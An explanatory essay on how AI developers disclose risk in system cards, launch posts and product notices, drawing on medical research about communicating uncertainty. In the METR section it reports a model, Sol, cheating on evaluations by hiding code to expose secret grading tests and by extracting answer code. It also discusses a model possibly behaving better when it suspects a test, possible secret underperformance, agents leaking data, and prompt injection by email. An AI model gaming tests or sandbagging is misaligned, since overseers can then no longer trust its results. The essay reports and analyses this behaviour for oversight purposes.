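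In July 2025, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice. It did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. By July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied the label in both fields to all three models in a new family, from the flagship, Sol, to the cheapest, Luna. The precaution may well have been right each time, but the label becomes less useful for choosing between models as more of them carry it.

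Critical is the level above High. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, which it had not yet released, was at this level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinions. It was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

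OpenAI's "cannot rule out" announcement about Astra was informative because OpenAI had not said the same about earlier models. The wording alone conveys little, since nobody can fully rule out an ability in any model. But OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical, so readers could infer that Astra had done better in the tests than any earlier model, and that OpenAI was worried enough to accept delays. They did not learn which tests Astra had done well in or how likely OpenAI thought it was that Astra had reached the Critical level.

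The pauses delayed a product that OpenAI wanted to sell, which is some evidence that the announcement was not advertising. A cynic might think it was, because calling a model almost too dangerous to release makes it sound very good.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that OpenAI, which had earlier been unsure, now believed that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI cited Astra's work on 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra had produced working attacks much more often than Sol and had found two unknown flaws in the process. It had also broken into a well-defended browser and taken control of an operating system.

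The system card, published two days later, added details that complicate the earlier account. Astra's first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, but experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own experts had watched Astra succeed against targets they considered hardened, so the two groups may have meant different things by the word. Specialists could investigate this disagreement once the system card was out, but not in August or on 1 September, because the details had not yet been published.

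OpenAI warned that its safeguards could slow, pause or stop ordinary customers' legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### A measurement that failed

Developers and testers can also publish a measurement together with the reasons not to trust it. The research group METR (2026) did this on 26 June with its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

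Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested the same way. In some tasks, it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the secret tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's result depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
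|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Its upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. For comparison, in November 2025 METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

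METR could have published only the 11.3 hours that its standard method produced. Readers would then not have known that another defensible way of counting gave a figure six times as large. With all three figures, they can see that the tasks were no longer a good test of this model, and that this was partly because of the model's behaviour. That is useful to know for anyone who plans to have the model mark its own work.

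METR still concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. It relied on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion depends partly on the developer's own tests.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns people not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

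METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI could catch Sol cheating and hiding its mistakes, because this meant OpenAI would probably catch something worse. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

Astra, the next flagship, received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol in OpenAI's replayed coding tasks. OpenAI reads this as better alignment, but METR's warning raises the possibility that Astra may have behaved better because it suspected a test. Astra showed signs of such suspicion in 9.6 per cent of the replays, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model had written down such a suspicion, and Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer flags.

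That is good evidence against the second possibility if Astra writes down what it suspects, but it may not always do so. AISI found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. OpenAI concedes that if Astra tried to underperform in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". OpenAI's experiments on this used a model that had been told to hide, so they do not show that Astra hides unprompted.

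### What ordinary users see

Most people who use these models will never open a system card. Astra's would take well over an hour to read. OpenAI also published a short safety overview, which repeats the seven points at the start of the card. Most of the points describe improvements, but one says that Astra's misbehaviour has become harder to monitor, so people who read only the overview still learn about the main regression.

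Launch posts are shorter still. Sam Altman's July 2025 post about ChatGPT agent is one of the better examples, because he both called the product experimental and explained how things might go wrong. A malicious email, for instance, could trick the agent into leaking a user's data. He also gave advice that users could follow without knowing anything about test scores, which was to give the agent only the access a task needs, such as a calendar to arrange a group dinner but nothing to buy clothes. He thought it riskier to tell the agent to deal with the night's emails without asking any questions.

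A year later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 with a post that promised its "most robust safeguards to date". The claim may be true, but it compares the safeguards only with OpenAI's earlier ones, so the company could repeat it at every launch as long as each set was slightly better than the last.

Notices inside the product reach far more people than model cards or system cards do. The line under ChatGPT's text box warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but it is the same whether the user asks about a recipe or a tax return. OpenAI added a more specific notice with Astra. If its monitor detects that the agent may be doing something unauthorised, ChatGPT can pause the task and ask the user to review the action before continuing. This notice is not boilerplate, because it appears only when the monitor detects a possible problem, but it cannot warn users about behaviour that the monitor misses.

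Terms of use mostly determine who pays if something goes wrong. When ChatGPT agent came out, OpenAI told users in its terms not to rely on its answers as their only source of truth. The terms also limited the company's liability to $100 or a year's fees, whichever was greater, as far as the law allowed. The same terms applied whether someone chatted about films or gave the agent access to their inbox.

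For the Astra card, OpenAI tested the model in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, and gave it deliberately ambiguous instructions. Under the default rule that the agent must ask before important actions, Astra disclosed data it should not have in 4.5 per cent of the relevant tests, made unauthorised transactions in 4.3 per cent, and took no destructive actions. The rates should be lower in ordinary use, because these tests were designed to cause trouble. Even so, someone like Matt Robb, whose agent gave away his address, might have wanted to see the disclosure rate before he listed his keyboard, and he would have had to find it in a table in the middle of the card.

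### Whether the cards serve readers or developers

Defenders of system cards can say that the cards were never meant for ordinary users to read. Mitchell's team had developers and policymakers in mind as well as users, and specialists do read today's cards closely. thezvi publishes long reviews of them, and outside testers such as Apollo and AISI use them to record their doubts. The Astra card also contains statements that a company interested only in protecting itself would be unlikely to volunteer, above all the admission that OpenAI might not catch a model that secretly underperformed.

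The developer chooses the tests, writes the card and decides when to publish it. By the time the card is published, the developer has already decided to release the model. OpenAI describes the section on Astra's safeguards as a public summary of a longer internal report, which its leaders relied on when they judged the safeguards sufficient. The public can read the reasons for that decision, but too late to influence it. The developer can also cite the card in its defense after an accident.

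How much protection a card gives probably depends on the kind of statement it contains. A general caution has no downside for the developer and covers almost any accident, so it is the most useful kind for the developer's lawyers but the least useful for a reader. An admission that nobody tested the agent on photographs would have warned Ines, but her lawyer could also use it to show that the company knew about the gap and sold the product anyway. Laws that require companies to publish their assessments can make them less tempted to hide such gaps, but only if somebody can check what the company left out.

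*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving outside auditors secure access to non-public information so that they can verify developers' safety claims as well as test the models. METR makes a narrower proposal in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which asks developers to share evidence about incidents inside the company and about whether their agents could do serious harm unnoticed. METR's latest evaluation covered Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It takes no payment for its evaluations but depends on developers for access. If a system card doesn't mention a behaviour, an auditor with the right to see test records could tell whether the developer looked for it and didn't find it, never looked for it, or found it and left it out.

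## Wording an unknown risk so that it informs

A developer can admit in a system card that it never tested an agent on photographs, but Ines needed to know this before she connected her files. She would read only a short notice. The best evidence on such notices comes from medicine, where researchers have tested several ways of telling people that little is known yet.

### Telling people that a drug is new

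In a national randomised trial, Schwartz and Woloshin (2011, *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*) asked American adults to choose between two drugs with the same benefits and side effects, one newly approved and the other approved eight years earlier. Some people got no further explanation. Others read that the FDA had approved the new drug, PAXCID, in 2009, and that with all new drugs, rare but serious side effects may emerge once larger numbers of people have used them. The explanation cut the share choosing the new drug from 66 to 47 per cent, according to their slides, *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products*.

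The older drug was the better choice, because after eight years of use it was less likely to have undiscovered harms. Many people seem not to have known this. In the same research, about 40 per cent of adults wrongly believed that the FDA approves only extremely effective drugs or drugs without serious side effects. The notice corrected a mistake that mattered to the choice, which may be why it worked when so many privacy notices had failed. Explanations that gave only the facts worked as well as those that also told people what to do.

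The PAXCID notice would be true of every new drug, so it could not help anyone choose between two new drugs. It passes the test for boilerplate only because an old drug would not carry it. A similar notice on AI agents would be less informative, since hardly any agent has been on sale for eight years, so nearly all would need the notice.

In a second comparison, people chose between a drug that reduced heart attacks and one that researchers had only shown to lower cholesterol. Without an explanation, 59 per cent chose the first drug. When people read that nobody knew whether the second drug would help patients feel better or live longer, 71 per cent chose the first. The choices were hypothetical, and people who are ill or in a hurry may choose differently.

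Small changes in wording can hide what experts are worried about. Belviq was a weight-loss drug, and companies had already withdrawn similar drugs that damaged the heart. The FDA approved it but required a long trial to check for heart attacks and strokes. Doctors reading the label learned only that Belviq's effect on such events "has not been established", which would be true of many drugs. Schwartz and Woloshin proposed telling them that the FDA had ordered the trial because it feared the drug might cause harm, and that the results were due by 2017. Even this wording would not have warned them about cancer. The trial found no increase in heart attacks or strokes, but it found more cancers among people taking the drug, and the maker withdrew it in 2020.

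### What stated uncertainty does to trust

A developer may fear that people will trust it less if it admits ignorance. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this with news-style texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some people read only a figure, while others also read a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

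Across four experiments with 4,249 people, the vague sentence lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations, while the range lowered it by only 0.15. This means that a randomly chosen person who saw the bare figure would trust it more than a randomly chosen person who read the vague sentence about 65 per cent of the time, and more than one who saw the range about 54 per cent of the time. With no effect, both would be 50 per cent. The vague sentence also slightly lowered trust in the people behind the figure, while the range had no detectable effect on that trust. In a live BBC News website article on unemployment, adding a range to the main figure did not measurably reduce trust in the figure among the 1,531 readers who answered questions about the article.

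Later experiments gave similar results. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) describes research from spring 2020 in which 10,519 people in 12 countries were told that about 17 per cent of people in their seventies who caught covid needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while adding that there was "some uncertainty" lowered it by 0.26.

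"This AI agent may behave unexpectedly" is closer to the vague sentence than to the range. If the results carry over, a developer that prints it may lose more trust than one that publishes a figure, while telling users less. But these experiments tested uncertainty about an existing estimate. A failure that nobody has thought of has no estimate, and the participants were not deciding whether to give software access to an inbox.

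People also paid little attention to how large the uncertainty was. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, and in the version that described the uncertainty in words, they changed "slightly higher or lower" to "a lot higher or lower". Neither change significantly affected how uncertain people thought the figure was. Readers apparently noticed the uncertainty but had nothing to compare it with. A developer that reports a failure rate should therefore put another product's rate next to it.

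If a figure of 17 per cent could really be 34, people should trust it less, and van der Bles and colleagues accept this. Losing trust does damage when it makes people turn down something that would have helped them. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier experiment about an imaginary pandemic, in which very uncertain messages made people less willing to be vaccinated and less trusting of the speaker. The messages included statements such as "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be".

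Their own experiment used milder wording. In November 2020, 328 British adults read an imaginary announcement about a covid vaccine. One group read that it was 60 per cent effective. The other read that it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective, that the data did not allow a better estimate, and that there might be things nobody knew yet. At first, both groups trusted the speaker equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. Both then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40 per cent. Trust and willingness fell in both groups, but fell further among people who had read the confident version.

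A developer of AI agents is in much the same position, since it can expect to find faults after release. But the benefit of a warning comes later, and only if something goes wrong, whereas the warning may put customers off on the first day. In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) also say they know of no research on what happens to trust when people hear about uncertainty repeatedly, as they would if an agent displayed its warning every morning.

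Their review also covers admissions that evidence is missing, which are closer to the case of an untested agent. The results are mixed. College students who read news about cancer research trusted scientists more when the scientists pointed out the limits of their own work, but shoppers in a repeat of the study did not. In another experiment, people trusted a scientist less when he described his own estimate of long covid as "of limited significance".

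Uncertainty can be unpleasant to hear about without making a decision harder. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* gives the example of a patient in chronic pain who learns that a drug's chance of helping is anywhere between 10 and 70 per cent, and who may still be quite certain that she wants it.

### Making the facts easy to find

Readers have to find a fact before it can affect their decision. Knapp, Raynor and colleagues (2011), in *Can user testing of a clinical trial patient information sheet make it fit-for-purpose?*, tested the ten-page, 3,200-word information sheet for a British leukaemia trial. They gave it to people aged 55 and over, asked each person 21 questions, such as what to do about an infection, and watched where they got stuck. They rewrote the sheet, tested it on new people, and rewrote it again.

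The final version of the sheet had a contents list, a summary at the front, clearer headings and shorter sentences. "Nausea and vomiting" became "feeling and being sick". In a randomised comparison, 8 of 55 people (15 per cent) who used the original sheet could find and understand all 21 facts, compared with 40 of 61 (66 per cent) who used the new one. Both groups spent about the same time reading, but those with the new sheet took 26 minutes to answer the questions instead of 42.

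The original sheet's main fault was its layout. People failed to find an answer 109 times, but found one and misunderstood it only 26 times. They did worst on a basic question, with only 18 of the 55 able to say what the trial was trying to find out. Although one of the researchers was a director of a company that sells this kind of testing, and the participants were only imagining that they had leukaemia, the difference is large. The testing is also cheap enough for any AI developer to copy.

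*Improved participants' understanding in a healthy volunteer study* (Koonrungsesomboon, Teekachunhatean and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial in Thailand of a consent form template from SIDCER, an international initiative on the ethical review of research. The researchers used the template to write a new form for a study of how a turmeric extract affects the heart drug digoxin. The new form was four pages long, compared with seven for the one real volunteers had signed. The researchers gave one of the two forms to each of 550 people, who could consult it while answering 21 questions. The pass mark was 80 per cent, and 82 per cent of people with the new form reached it, compared with 60 per cent of those with the old one.

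Part of that difference arose because the old form omitted or left unclear six of the 21 points in the test. But people with the new form also did better on nine points that both forms covered, including the foreseeable risks.

Both trials measured how well people understood facts that somebody already knew. Knapp and colleagues had earlier tested and improved the TGN1412 information sheet in the same way, but they kept the meaning of the sheets they rewrote. The TGN1412 sheet did not mention cytokine storms, so no change of layout could have warned the London volunteers about them. The method could still help with unknown risks if a developer asked users, after they read a notice, which kinds of file nobody had tested and whether the agent might harm them in a way that was not on the list. If most of them answered no to the second question, the developer would know that its list of faults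 was falsely reassuring them.

A table can make a missing fact visible. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, describe a one-page summary of a prescription drug, built around a table comparing what happened to people who did and did not take it. They report that in national randomised trials, most consumers understood the box and made better decisions with it. Their slides include a version for Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug that the FDA approved after one year of a two-year trial. In the table, 76 per cent of patients on the drug had no relapses, compared with 53 per cent on a placebo. The row for change in disability contains only the word "Unknown". Patients are more likely to notice that word than to notice that a leaflet left out disability. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* similarly recommends using empty cells in a standard table to show where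 evidence is missing.

### The black triangle and the vaccine fact sheets

Britain's drug regulator, and later the European Union, adopted a permanent scheme for marking medicines with a short record. The leaflet carries a black triangle and the sentence "This medicinal product is subject to additional monitoring." For a drug with a new active ingredient, the triangle normally stays for five years. It also encourages doctors and patients to report side effects, which helps to identify unknown ones. Schwartz and Woloshin report that in 2006 the US Institute of Medicine called for a similar scheme, along with a two-year ban on advertising new drugs to the public.

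The triangle passes the test for boilerplate, because long-established drugs usually do not have one. But the shape has no obvious connection with newness, so it helps only people who have learned what it means. The sentence beside it does not explain that the drug is under extra monitoring because experience with it is limited, so a patient could easily find it comforting, as many healthy volunteers did when they heard how closely a clinic would watch them. The triangle also looks the same whether 500 people have tried the drug or 50,000. *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians*, a study of European leaflets for cancer drugs, makes a related criticism, that patients cannot use the leaflets to tell drugs with a worthwhile benefit from those whose benefit is very uncertain.

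When the FDA authorises an unapproved product in an emergency, American law requires that recipients be told, as far as is practicable, about the known and potential benefits and risks, and "the extent to which such benefits and risks are unknown". The rules for ordinary trials do not require any account of how much is unknown.

The first covid vaccine fact sheets, issued in December 2020, partly met this requirement. The Pfizer-BioNTech sheet included a warning that the listed side effects might not be all of them and that "serious and unexpected side effects may occur". Moderna used the same words, so the warning could not help anyone choose between the two vaccines. But the sheets also gave the number of trial volunteers who had received at least one dose, about 20,000 for Pfizer-BioNTech and 15,400 for Moderna. By the rule of three, a harm that none of 20,000 people suffered could still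 affect one person in 6,700. Few people offered a vaccine would have done that calculation, but the sheets could have included the result. In June 2021, after Americans had received hundreds of millions of doses, the FDA added a warning about a rare inflammation of the heart, seen mainly in young men.

### Rewriting one sentence

King advises researchers to admit uncertainty and then add a few facts specific to the study. A developer could likewise add facts about the agent to the warning "This AI agent may behave unexpectedly". The example below uses invented figures and an imaginary agent that sorts files, like the one Ines used.

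> Our staff and one outside testing company gave this agent 10,000 jobs over six weeks. In four of them it deleted a file that it should have kept. All the jobs used office documents. Nobody has tested it on photographs or video, or in folders that several people share. Our tests missed a serious fault in seven of our last 20 releases. The worst harm we think plausible is that the agent permanently deletes every file it can reach. You can limit this harm by giving the agent copies of your files. Six of our engineers read every report of lost files, and any of them can switch the agent off for all users. If we find a new serious fault, the agent will show you a notice before it starts another job.

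The original sentence is boilerplate because it fits any agent, whereas the record of serious faults in past releases would differ from one developer to another. If a rival had looked just as hard and found such faults in only two of its last 20 releases, the reader would have a reason to prefer the rival.

The sentence about photographs would matter most to her. An accountant who has only spreadsheets could reasonably ignore it, so the same notice would lead the two of them to different decisions. She could judge the risk of a fault like the one with the new camera format only from the record of past releases.

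Other parts of the notice are less informative. Any agent with the same access could delete every file it can reach, so from that warning Ines learns about the access she is granting but little about this agent. The warning is still useful because it comes with advice she can follow. Any developer can also promise to read complaints and send out notices, so these promises are informative only if somebody can check whether the developer kept them last time.

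### Length, competition, attackers and false precision

The new version is about 130 words long, compared with six for the original. Most people could read it in under a minute, but they would soon tire of reading one for every product they use. The developer could put the line "Not tested on photographs or video" beside the button that connects the agent to a folder, with the rest one tap away. User testing would show whether that line was a good choice. The notice should leave out minor faults, since they could make the serious ones seem less worrying.

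A developer that discloses an unknown risk may also lose customers. In the PAXCID experiment, more than a quarter of the people who would otherwise have chosen the new drug (19 of every 66) did not choose it. If only one developer published its record, it would look worse than a rival that had tested less and kept quiet. It could win some customers back by testing the agent on photographs and deleting the sentence, which would be the best outcome for everybody. It might also keep more trust when a fault appeared, if Batteux and colleagues' result for an imaginary announcement holds for real ones. But a company that expects to lose customers at launch is unlikely to go first. A rule that made every developer answer the same questions would remove most of this disadvantage, and a blank answer would then stand out as "Unknown" does in the table for Tysabri.

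A list of untested areas could also help attackers. There is little risk in disclosing that an agent has never been tested on sorting holiday pictures. But if the developer has not tested whether a malicious email can take over the agent, saying so would show criminals where to start. In that case, the developer could give the details to an outside tester and tell users only that its security testing is incomplete and that they should keep the agent away from their email for now. Because a company might call every embarrassing gap a security matter, the outside tester would need to see the full list and be free to object.

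The figures may look more exact than they are. Twenty past releases are too few to give a precise rate of serious faults. Giving the count instead of a percentage helps, because readers can see how small the sample is. A range would also help, and the experiments suggest that it would reduce readers' trust only slightly. The figure of four deletions in 10,000 jobs is more likely to mislead, because it covers only office documents. The developer should never print that figure without the sentence that follows it.

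The estimate of the worst harm is the weakest part of the notice, because it depends on what the developer has imagined. For example, the developer might foresee that an agent could delete files but not that it could upload them. The developer could instead list what the agent is technically able to do, such as read, move, delete and send files. An engineer can check that list against the permissions in the software without predicting how the agent will behave.
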